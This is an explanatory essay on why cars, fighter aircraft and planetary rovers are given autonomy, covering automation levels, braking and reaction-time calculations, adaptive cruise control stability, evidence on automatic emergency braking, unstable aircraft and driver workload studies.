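# Why safety-critical systems are given autonomy, and why their behaviour is hard to specify

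## What autonomy means in a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or destroy something irreplaceable. Cars, aircraft, pacemakers and spacecraft all qualify. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adapts an older definition that also counts serious damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a robot alone on Mars qualifies even though there is no one nearby to hurt, because no one could recover it if it drove off a ledge.

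Machines have at least partly controlled safety-critical systems for more than a century. According to the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), the Sperry autopilot of 1912 could hold an aircraft straight and level with nobody working the stick, and at a Paris show in 1914 an aircraft flew steadily past while both its pilots stood on the wings. Engineers who want to give machines more control than that usually say that people react too slowly, already have too much to attend to, or cannot be where the machine is.

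Three kinds of machine recur in the argument: cars, fighter aircraft and planetary rovers. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a set speed and slows it when necessary to keep a chosen gap to the car ahead. The driver still steers and must watch the road. The usual example of a fighter aircraft is the American F-16, which its designers made so unstable that it needs a computer to stay in the air. Some F-16s also carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. A radio signal can take many minutes to reach a planetary rover, so operators cannot steer it in real time. The recent Mars rovers therefore carry AutoNav, software that maps the ground ahead and picks a path across it.

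### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine carries out a task by rules that people fixed in advance for conditions they foresaw. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on at one temperature and off at another. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, explains that a thermostat is not autonomous because its goals never change, its controller is a fixed two-state switch, and its temperature readings need no interpretation.

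With ordinary cruise control, the driver sets a speed and the car adjusts the throttle to hold it. The driver still steers, and brakes when a lorry pulls out. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal and watches while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. The machine's share is still automation, because it applies one rule to the car's speed and, left alone, would not slow down for a queue of traffic.

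Autonomy means that a machine chooses its own actions, within limits set by people, in conditions that nobody fully foresaw. When a rover picks its path, people on Earth have named the destination and engineers have written the rules for judging a slope or a rock, but nobody has drawn the route because nobody has seen that ground up close. In teleoperation, by contrast, a person steers the machine from a distance over a communication link, so a teleoperated robot can be very sophisticated and still have no autonomy.

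The same drone can be teleoperated, automatic or autonomous. David Scheidt of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory described these modes at a military communications conference covered by the defence news outlet C4ISRNET. Under teleoperation, a human flies the drone with a throttle or joystick. In automatic mode, the human sets a waypoint and the drone controls its own throttle and rudder. In autonomous mode, the human acts more as a supervisor than as a pilot. Scheidt added that a truly autonomous system is one whose designers did not consider every possibility at design time. By that definition, a truly autonomous system always has a gap in its specification (the statement of what the machine must do, in terms of its inputs and outputs).

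The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, defines autonomy differently. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) calls a system automated if it follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation, and autonomous if it can put together and select among courses of action to reach a goal. A chess program passes this test because it composes and selects plans, but it arguably fails Scheidt's because the rules already cover everything that can happen in a game. For machines that can kill people, Scheidt's test seems more useful because it focuses on the cases nobody planned for.

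The boundary between automation and autonomy is blurred. The National Research Council compared advanced forms of each on seventeen characteristics and found that no single one separates them. Both usually react to the environment and reduce tedious work. The differences are mostly of degree. For example, automation "rarely" deals with situations beyond the routine, while autonomy "usually" does. The council also lists mistakes of perception and judgment as possible for autonomy but not applicable to automation. An autonomous system might mistake a shadow for a rock, whereas a thermostat can break but does not make that kind of judgment.

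An autonomous system can still allow people to intervene. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation standards, defined an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene. The council called this definition unfortunate, because hardly anyone would design such an aircraft, and proposed replacing "does not allow" with "does not require".

### The control loop and who does each step

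A person or machine controlling a vehicle repeats the same loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, acting, and sensing again to find out what the action did. The council used a four-step version (observe, orient, decide, act) that began as a theory of air combat in the Vietnam era. "Orient" covers making sense of the raw observations, which roboticists tend to call perception. A pilot may go through the loop once to change heading, while a digital flight control system may go through it 30 times a second.

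Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made a design tool out of a similar breakdown. Their steps are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer asks about each step separately how much of it the machine should do. Applied to cars and a rover, the split looks roughly like this:

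| Step | Ordinary cruise control | Adaptive cruise control | Rover picking a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Car measures its own speed; driver watches the road | Car also measures the gap ahead; driver watches the rest | Rover photographs the ground |
| Analyse it | Driver judges the traffic | Car works out whether it is closing on the car ahead; driver judges the rest | Rover maps rocks and slopes |
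| Choose an action | Driver sets the speed and decides when to brake | Car decides when to slow for the car ahead; driver makes the other decisions | Rover chooses the path; people choose the destination |
| Carry it out | Car works the throttle; driver steers and brakes | Car works throttle and brakes; driver steers | Rover drives |

The choice matters because, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Someone who used to brake now watches a machine brake, which is a different job. Frost, Goebel and Celaya's *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* summarises how to judge a design with the model. The primary criteria are the design's effects on the person's workload (how much of their limited attention and working memory the task takes up), situation awareness (knowing what is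 around you, what it means and what it will do next), complacency, and loss of skills they no longer practise. The secondary criteria are the machine's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions.

The step of choosing an action also has a ten-level scale, which goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the person afterwards; at level 10 it does not involve the person at all. In a safety-critical system the change from level 5 to level 6 is perhaps the biggest, because a distracted operator who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

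Cars have their own scale, set by the engineering standards body SAE International. Level 0 has no automation. At level 1 the car assists, as with ACC on its own, but the driver keeps full awareness and control. At level 2 the car manages both speed and steering in some conditions, such as motorway driving, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the car monitors the road, but the driver must respond when it signals for help. A level 4 car drives itself in limited areas or circumstances, and a level 5 car never needs a human.

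The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many of the studies of autonomy levels that the Pentagon had paid for, and advised it to abandon such scales. The report pointed out that one machine can be at several levels at once, and that the right split between person and computer may change from one phase of a mission to the next. In its view, the scales also focus attention on the computer, when success depends on how computer and operator work together. The SAE levels are still a useful shorthand for cars, but for a fighter or a rover it is more informative to name the task and say which steps the person and the computer each do.

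### Fitts's list

The question of which jobs to give machines is older than any of these schemes. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), written by ten psychologists planning research for American air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

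In one experiment the group cited, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see their instruments and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. The group noted that an autopilot would respond much more quickly. The group also described a person doing hard mental work as "essentially a one-channel computer", able to attend properly to only one problem at a time.

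Fitts's list already includes two of the modern reasons for autonomy, people's slow reactions and limited attention. It doesn't cover the third, that some places are inaccessible to people, because it compares a person and a machine who could both do the job. In one respect the list is an argument against autonomy, because the psychologists treated flexibility in the face of "a unique and unforeseen problem" as a human strength. An autonomous machine, in Scheidt's sense, has to do some of what the list reserved for people.

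The group compared people only with "present-day machines", and parts of the human column are now out of date. Machines can now recognise patterns well enough to find the rocks in a photograph, for example. The group's warning about monitoring has held up better. They believed that people on the whole make poor monitors, and they urged great caution in assuming that someone can watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. They suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead, but offered this as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

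### The benefits that official advisers claim

By the 2010s several official bodies had set out what autonomy was for. The National Research Council considered military aircraft, spacecraft and planetary rovers evidence that systems with some autonomy can enable new types of missions, improve safety and "optimize" the workload of pilots and remote operators. It also warned that autonomous systems introduce uncertainties if nobody assesses them thoroughly in abnormal as well as normal conditions, and that the cost of designing, testing and certifying them may cancel out the operator's savings on staff.

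Defence advisers were keener on autonomy. The Defense Science Board task force of 2012 listed its benefits as persistence without fatigue, access to dangerous places, reactions at speeds beyond human ability and, "with proper design", a lighter mental load on operators. The Defense Science Board study of 2016 found autonomy useful when decisions must be rapid, data are too numerous or varied, communications are intermittent, the action needs complex coordination, or the mission is dangerous or long. Signe Redfield of the Naval Research Laboratory went furthest, arguing at the conference C4ISRNET reported on that the military had to move towards autonomy because it made a large class of otherwise intractable problems solvable.

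These are mostly advocates of autonomy. The 2012 task force was told to find ways of using autonomy "more aggressively", and it and its successor mostly described advantages, which make a weaker case for autonomy than a need would. The 2016 study acknowledged that the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles were remotely operated rather than autonomous. Scheidt, who was more careful than Redfield, thought decision speed was a good argument for autonomy where decisions have to be made faster than humans can think, but a weaker one the more time there is.

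### When a task needs autonomy

A task needs autonomy, rather than just benefiting from it, if it meets two conditions. First, no person can do the task in time with the attention they have available, from anywhere a person can be, on site or remote. Second, no simpler machine or slower mission would be enough.

The first condition combines the three usual reasons, but it covers every person who might do the job. For example, a pilot may be overloaded while a second crew member has attention to spare. Advocates tend to skip the second condition. A simpler machine might be a fixed rule, a barrier or a better display, and a slower mission might be a rover that stops and waits for instructions. Whether a slower mission would "serve" depends on what somebody wants done and by when, which sceptics emphasise.

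Military drones show how the test works. Satellite control links let operators sit very far from the aircraft, but the delay on the link kept them from flying it by hand in real time. Since nobody was on board either, no person could do the job in time, and the first condition held. The National Research Council describes how navigation by waypoints and automatic take-off and landing took over. The designers of the Global Hawk drone left the stick and rudder pedals out of its first ground station in 1998. This automation was enough, so on this test the delay created no need for autonomy. Even a lost link need not create one, because the drone can follow a fixed rule and fly home. The drone would need autonomy only if it had to stay and carry on with a job that nobody could lay out for it beforehand.

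## The argument from reaction time: braking, following distance and unstable aircraft

Every response takes time to begin, and in some tasks a person's response begins too late. Control delay is the time from an event to the first effective response, by a person or a machine. A person cannot do a task if

control delay + time the action takes > time available.

The inequality applies to machines too. A machine helps when its shorter delay brings the total time under the limit. If the action alone takes longer than the time available, even an instant response will be too late.

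A car at speed v travels v × delay before the brakes take hold, then v²/(2a) while it slows at a rate a. Highway engineers add the same two distances to get the stopping distance. According to *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers should be able to see at least that far ahead at every point on a road, so that a car near the design speed can stop before it reaches a stationary object. Roads that meet this standard already allow for human delay, so the argument from reaction time is about obstacles that appear within the stopping distance, such as a van pulling out of a side road, and about drivers who were not looking.

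### How long drivers take to brake

The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a guide for road-safety practitioners, divides a driver's reaction into detection, identification, decision and response. Reaction time typically runs from when the object enters the driver's field of view to when the driver begins to press the pedal or turn the wheel. The brakes then take a moment to act, and Visual Expert, a human-factors website, counts this delay separately as device response time. A machine also needs time for comparable steps.

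The delay depends mostly on whether the driver expects to brake. Drivers who know exactly when and where a signal will come can move a foot from accelerator to brake in 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and roughly 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into their path. Age, mental load and urgency shift these averages. The median response to a yellow light is under one second when the driver is close to the stop line, so drivers in real emergencies may respond in less than 1.5 seconds.

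Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) and can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. An obstacle appears 80 m ahead. Braking takes 64 m, however long the delay before it starts.

| Who brakes | Delay | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.3 s | 73 m | Stops 7 m short |
| Driver who knows when and where to brake | 0.7 s | 85 m | Hits at about 9 m/s |
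| Driver responding to brake lights | 1.25 s | 102 m | Hits at about 17 m/s |
| Surprised driver | 1.5 s | 109 m | Hits at about 20 m/s |

The 0.3 seconds for the automatic system is an assumption, and the drivers' figures leave out brake lag, which would make them slightly worse. To stop within 80 m, the car needs a total delay of no more than about 0.52 seconds. Even a driver who is waiting for the signal takes longer than that, so the conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how long a surprised driver takes to react.

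The automatic system prevents a crash that the surprised driver would have had only if the obstacle is between 73 m and 109 m away. Beyond 109 m, the surprised driver also stops in time. Under 73 m, neither car stops in time, but the automatic one hits the obstacle more slowly. At 40 m, for example, the surprised driver hits it at the full 30 m/s before braking, while the automatic car hits it at about 22 m/s, with roughly half the energy.

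Driving more slowly would also work, if people accept the lower speed. At 24.5 m/s (88 km/h), a driver with a 1.5-second delay can stop within 80 m.

### Following distance and adaptive cruise control

A driver in traffic usually has an easier problem, because the car ahead also needs distance to stop. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances are equal, so the gap only has to cover the distance the follower travels during its control delay. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 1.25 seconds to respond to brake lights needs a gap of 37.5 m, whereas a system with a delay of 0.3 seconds would need only 9 m.

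ACC automates this gap-keeping. A radar or camera measures the distance d to the car ahead, and the system works out how fast that distance is changing. It then computes the gap it ought to have:

desired gap = d0 + h·v

Here d0 is the gap at a standstill, v is the car's own speed and h is a time gap that the driver picks from a few settings. With d0 = 5 m and h = 1.5 s, the desired gap at 30 m/s is 50 m. A simple control law then sets the acceleration from the error in the gap and the difference in speed:

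acceleration = k1·(d − desired gap) + k2·(speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The constants k1 and k2, called gains, determine how strongly the car reacts to each error. Suppose k1 is 0.1 and k2 is 0.5, the actual gap is 40 m, which is 10 m too short, and the car ahead is 2 m/s slower. The law gives 0.1 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2 m/s², which is moderate braking. The system sends this command to the engine and brakes, measures again, and repeats the cycle many times a second.

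Designers limit how hard ACC may brake, partly for comfort and partly because a false reading could otherwise cause an emergency stop. With a limit of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s would need 150 m to stop even if it began braking without delay, which is further than the surprised driver needs. ACC may spare the driver some work, but it leaves emergency braking to the driver or to automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent.

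### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. If each driver or system brakes a little harder than the one in front, light braking by one car can stop the traffic further back. If the disturbance grows by 10% per car, a 2 m/s drop in speed becomes about 5 m/s after ten cars and about 13 m/s after twenty.

For the simple law above, it is possible to work out exactly when this happens. Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls in a regular wave with angular frequency ω. The follower's speed then also rises and falls, and the square of the ratio between the follower's wave and the leader's is

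(k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k2 + k1·h)²ω²).

The ratio stays at or below 1 for every frequency if

k1·h² + 2·k2·h ≥ 2.

With the gains in the example, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives 1.725, so the line is string unstable, while a gap of 2 seconds gives 2.4, which makes it stable. The line becomes stable at a gap of about 1.7 seconds, but longer gaps mean fewer cars fit on the road. The formula ignores delays in the sensors and brakes, which make the condition harder to meet.

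In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) used the ACC of a 2015 luxury electric car to follow another vehicle, and recorded the car's speed, its spacing and the difference in speed. They then fitted a car-following model to the data for the shortest and longest following settings. The best-fit models were string unstable at both settings, although a moderately long line of such cars still damped some disturbances. Both can be true because, under the formula, a wave's growth depends on how long it takes to rise and fall. In the example with a 1.5-second gap, waves that take longer than about 38 seconds will grow, while quicker ones shrink.

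A single car is weak evidence about the market, so the group then tested seven commercially available systems for *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019). All seven were string unstable. In heavy traffic such systems, like human drivers, can produce phantom jams, which have no apparent cause. The paper noted that ACC with a data link between cars had achieved string stability in experiments, even with human drivers in the line, but that no car with such a link was yet on sale.

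Road tests by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also found that commercial ACC reacted no faster than human drivers. The cars dated from the 2010s, and newer systems may do better. Although a machine can in principle respond much faster than a person, the ACC in these cars did not, so it is weak evidence for the argument from reaction time.

### What automatic emergency braking has achieved

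Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a better test of the argument because it acts only when little time is left. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarises the 2021 US law behind the federal mandate. The law calls for systems that alert the driver to an imminent collision and "automatically apply the brakes if the driver fails to do so".

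The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for the non-profit MITRE to analyse. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, to police crash reports from 16 states. The linked data covered 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

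Nobody recorded how far each car had driven or in what traffic, so the analysts needed another measure of exposure. They used crashes in which someone else ran into the back of the car, assuming that a car's own AEB has no effect on those. If cars without AEB hit the car in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49%. The analysts also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors, and further corrected for the tendency of newer models to crash less anyway.

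| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| The same, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| The same, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists and similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| The same, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

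The bottom two rows are for pedestrian AEB, a version designed to detect people on foot as well as vehicles.

AEB has also improved. PARTS estimated that it reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% for 2021 to 2023, although the executive summary gives 44% and 53%. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reported a rise from 46% to 52%, based on an earlier PARTS analysis of the same vehicles.

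A different method gives a similar result for pickup trucks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by insurers, used police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020 to calculate how often pickups ran into other vehicles, per registered vehicle per year. AEB cut the rate by 43%, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. This method is a useful check on PARTS's approach because it does not use struck cars for comparison.

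These effects are large, but automatic braking may not account for all of the benefit. Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had a forward collision warning, so some drivers may have braked sooner because they heard an alarm. The PARTS figures cannot separate the two effects. The analysts also didn't know whether drivers had switched AEB off, and any who had would make the system look less effective than it is when working.

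The lower figure for serious and fatal crashes is roughly what we would expect from the stopping distances. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at high speed reacting sooner saves a smaller share of the total stopping distance. PARTS suggests that serious and fatal crashes may also involve impaired drivers and other conditions, including high speeds, that AEB was not designed to handle.

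PARTS does not explain the small effect on crashes with pedestrians, but perception is probably part of the problem. Being able to brake in 0.3 seconds does not help if the system fails to recognise someone in the dark. In tests of 2025 models, reported in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, AEB systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact in low light and at high speed.

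### Braking for nothing

A system that brakes without waiting for the driver can also brake when nothing is there. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into 1.73 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of such braking (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). By April 2024 the investigation covered about 3 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported 2,876 complaints, and 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. A separate investigation under the same title covers another 295,125 Hondas, with 475 reported incidents.

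Lorry drivers have similar complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, from the American trucking press, reports that drivers blamed false activations on the shadow of an overpass or on guardrails along a curve. It also reports that NHTSA has been investigating false braking on certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane.

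The benefits still look much larger than the harm. PARTS counted 115,223 crashes in which a car with AEB hit the vehicle in front, and if AEB prevents about half of such crashes, it prevented a similar number. The comparison is rough because it covers different cars. Complaint counts are also unreliable, because many drivers never file a complaint and some who do may be wrong about the cause.

False braking is still a problem for the argument from reaction time. A driver who has too little time to brake also has too little time to notice that the machine is wrong and override it, so the machine's judgment has to be good enough to rely on without a human check.

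Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait until a collision is nearly certain, but waiting uses up distance. A car at 62 mph (27.7 m/s) that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay needs about 63 m to stop. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the system has to decide to brake more than two seconds before the car would hit it, when an attentive driver might still be about to brake or change lanes. If the system waits another second, it can make the crash slower but can't prevent it.

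### The American rule

The 62 mph figure comes from the federal rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarizes the rule's main requirements for new cars and light trucks. The vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians by day and night, and apply the brakes at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

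In January 2025, carmakers asked a court to overturn the rule. They consider it unrealistic to require a car to stop from 62 mph without contact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The court paused the case in February while the government reviewed the rule.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", and asked for data on false braking. The proposal is open to public comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quoted the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

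Nearly all new American cars already have AEB. Under a voluntary agreement of 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last target. The agreement's standard was low, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph. Many current systems do much better, but the dispute over the federal rule is about whether they can avoid the crash altogether at motorway speed, and in the dark.

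### Aircraft that no pilot could steady

An attentive driver can often make up for slow reactions by leaving a longer gap, but the pilot of a very unstable aircraft has no similar option. The X-29, an experimental American jet of the 1980s, had forward-swept wings and small control surfaces called canards near the nose, a design NASA (2021) describes as highly unstable. Its centre of gravity was far behind the point where the lift effectively acted, which HistoryNet's *Can you identify this forward-swept-wing X-plane?* says made it unstable "beyond even a test pilot's ability to compensate".

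A conventional aircraft tends to correct itself. If a gust pushes the nose up, the change in airflow pushes it down again, and the pilot can take a moment to respond. NASA explains that these aircraft achieve stability by balancing the lift on the wing with a downward load on the tail. The drawback is that the wing has to produce extra lift to carry that load. A very stable aircraft also resists the pilot's attempts to turn it. The F-16's designers gave up stability for agility, and the X-29's designers went much further.

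In an unstable aircraft, a small disturbance makes the forces that caused it stronger, so it grows exponentially. If it doubles in time T, then by the end of the control delay it has grown by a factor of

2^(delay/T).

If the doubling time T is 0.15 seconds, a disturbance grows fourfold during a delay of 0.3 seconds, which would be a very quick reaction for a person. During a delay of 1.5 seconds, it grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In theory, a gust that tipped the nose by a tenth of a degree would by then have swung it through 102 degrees, although the aircraft would have gone out of control long before that. The X-29's computers sent up to 40 commands a second to the control surfaces. In the 25 milliseconds between two commands, a disturbance with the same doubling time grows by about 12%.

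Stronger controls add little to the time available to react. Suppose a gust tips the nose by 1 degree and the controls can correct a deviation of up to 4 degrees. With T = 0.15 seconds, the correction must begin within 0.3 seconds. If engineers double the power of the controls, so that they can correct 8 degrees, the limit rises only to 0.45 seconds. Each further doubling adds another 0.15 seconds. A pilot who needs 1.5 seconds to react would require controls about 250 times as powerful as the original.

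No person, on board or on the ground, could meet these limits, and a warning would not help because the corrections never stop. The X-29 is therefore stronger evidence than AEB that some tasks need a machine. Its designers created that need by choosing an unstable aircraft over a stable one that a pilot could fly by hand, but the benefits of the unstable design are available only with the computer.

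### Fast control without autonomy

The X-29's computers still had very little autonomy. The pilot decided where to go and moved the stick. The computers turned the stick's movements into movements of the control surfaces and held the aircraft steady, following rules that engineers had worked out beforehand from the aircraft's known behaviour. Their inputs were quantities such as attitude and speed, which need no more interpretation than a thermostat's temperature reading. The first F-16s used analogue electronics, so their control rules were built into the circuits.

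The task was demanding because the system had to act quickly and a failure could destroy the aircraft. The X-29 carried three redundant channels so that a single fault would not leave it without control. But this was still automation, because engineers could describe in advance nearly everything the system had to do, at least within the speeds and manoeuvres for which they designed it.

AEB is closer to autonomy. Its actions are just as limited, because it can only warn and brake, but it has to recognise whether a shape ahead is a lorry, a pedestrian or the shadow of a bridge. Nobody can list every scene a car will meet. The false alarms on shadows and the trouble in low light are both failures of recognition, and a faster processor or a stronger brake would not necessarily fix either.

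Fast reactions require full autonomy only when a machine must also choose between courses of action, in a situation nobody specified in advance, before a person could. A car might have half a second to choose between braking, swerving onto a verge that may not be clear, and accepting a minor collision to avoid a worse one. AEB, as the American rule defines it, only brakes, so it does not make that choice.

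## The argument from workload: more to watch than one person can

A person may be quick enough to do each task on its own and still fail when several come at once. Suppose a pilot needs 6 seconds in every 10 to hold formation, 3 seconds in every 10 to check the radar and 4 seconds in every 20 to talk on the radio. These tasks need 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of the pilot's time. The total is 1.1, which is more than the pilot has, so something will be late or left out.

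Adding up the three shares leaves out memory. Working memory holds only a handful of items, which fade within seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. A pilot who turns from the radar to the radio has to remember the radar picture or rebuild it afterwards, and none of the shares includes the time needed to rebuild it.

Adding up tasks can also overstate the workload, because people can do some tasks at the same time. According to the American psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, tasks compete most when they need the same sense, the same kind of thinking (spatial or verbal) or the same kind of response (hand or voice). A driver can listen to directions while steering, but has to look away from the road to read them. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) similarly notes that someone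 who is steering has to look at the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds, which rules out long looks at a screen but not mental arithmetic.

People can also perform badly when they have too little to do. In one simulator experiment in that review, 25 people had to press a switch when a red lamp lit up. They took an average of 1.06 seconds when driving by hand and 1.73 seconds when the car drove itself, and many complained of drowsiness after sessions of only ten minutes. However, two other simulator experiments found that people responded faster under automation.

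### How researchers measure workload

The usual tool for measuring workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The average is a score from 0 to 100. In *Streamlining NASA task load index for simulated fighter missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) found that three of the six scales (mental demand, time pressure and frustration) were enough when time was short. Because people fill it in afterwards, the questionnaire is poor at catching peaks in workload. Two minutes of overload in an hour's flight may barely change the score, even though a pilot is most likely to crash in those minutes.

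Researchers can instead give people a second task, such as matching figures on a screen, and count how much of it they complete. The count is more objective than a rating, but it measures only the kind of spare capacity that the second task uses. The second task may also draw attention away from the main one.

Heart rate and eye movements can be recorded continuously, but heart rate also responds to fear, exertion and getting used to the laboratory. In one simulator study, average heart rate fell from 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving to 75.6 in automated driving, but every participant had done the manual drive first and the automated drive last. Other studies in the review found that heart rate drops during a session anyway.

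### What automation takes off a driver

de Winter and colleagues combined 37 studies with 1,049 participants to find out how much automation reduces a driver's workload. They compared manual driving, ACC, and "highly automated driving", in which the car controls both speed and steering.

| Measure | Manual | ACC | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX or similar rating, 0–100 (32 studies) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
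| Tasks completed on a screen in the car, manual = 100 (12 studies) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) lowered workload ratings in 22 of 24 studies, but not by much, probably because drivers still have to watch the road to steer. When the car also steers, drivers can complete more than two and a half times as much work on a screen.

Automation has almost no effect on how well drivers do side tasks that need no looking. In one study, drivers judged whether sentences heard over a hands-free phone made sense, while remembering words from them. They made 67.0 correct judgments on average with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and 67.3 without it. In another experiment, drivers' performance at twenty questions did not differ significantly between manual and highly automated driving. There are few such experiments, but they fit Wickens's theory. Automation seems to have freed the drivers'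 eyes and hands more than their memory.

Only three of the 37 studies used real vehicles. In two of them, ACC lowered workload ratings by 3 and 5 points. In the third, which used military trucks, automated convoy driving lowered them by 11 points, about half the average reduction for highly automated driving. The large effects therefore come mostly from simulators, where a crash can't hurt anyone.

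Automation can make drivers more or less aware of their surroundings, depending on what they do with the attention it frees. In one simulator study, researchers froze the screen and asked about the traffic. Drivers using adaptive cruise control got 83% of the answers right, against 68% for manual drivers. When military drivers were told to look out for objects, they spotted 47% of them in an automated convoy and 39% when driving by hand. But when drivers had another visual task, they noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars beside the road while using automation, compared with 77% while driving manually.

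Nobody tells ordinary drivers to look for objects. A European road trial found that drivers using ACC were about three times as likely as manual drivers to be doing something else, such as reading a map. In an American trial with 66 drivers, they did something else 19% of the time whether or not they used ACC.

On-road evidence has grown slowly since then. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and reported in 2017 that her awareness increased with the automation on, but she is a single, unusually expert driver. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (2016), de Winter, Stanton and colleagues tested automation that sometimes failed. Mental and physical demand fell, but drivers found automated speed control more frustrating than driving by hand, and they often failed to react to a fault when the car was moving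 slowly.

A workload rating of 43.5 for manual driving doesn't suggest that drivers are at their limit. One person can handle ordinary driving, so ACC makes it easier but isn't necessary. Drivers are more likely to be overloaded at particular moments, such as at a busy junction in the rain, when ACC is of little use.

### One pilot, many jobs

A fighter pilot has to fly, navigate, read sensors, talk and fight, sometimes all within a few seconds. Roza's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots* quotes the historian Peter Aleshire on the F-16's "bewildering onslaught of information". The head-up display alone shows 20 key items, and the switches on the stick give the thumb about sixteen choices. Radio calls arrive from other jets, from the ground and from radar aircraft.

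The traditional remedy is to add a second person. In air traffic control, an example given by the National Research Council, one controller watches the radar and directs aircraft while a second handles data and longer-range planning. Some fighters, such as the F-14 and F-15E, have a second seat for a crew member who operates the radar and weapons. But a second seat adds weight, requires another trained person and puts another life at risk, so many air forces prefer to leave the job to one pilot.

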